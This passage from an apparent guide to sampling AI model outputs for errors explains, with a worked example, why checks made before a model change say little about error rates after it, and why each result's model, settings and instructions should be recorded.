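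Finally, a sample is evidence only about the kind of work it came from. Choi and colleagues assume that the mix of questions and the judge's behaviour stay the same, and the other calculations need similar assumptions. A new model, a new task or an edited instruction file can suddenly change the error rate. If a team checks 10 results a day and its provider replaces the model on the 26th of a 30-day month, only 50 of that month's 300 checks apply to the new model. Even if all 300 checks find no errors, up to 6% of the new model's results could be wrong, rather than the 1% limit that the month's total suggests. Recording the model, settings and instructions behind each result lets the team separate checks made before a change from those made after it.
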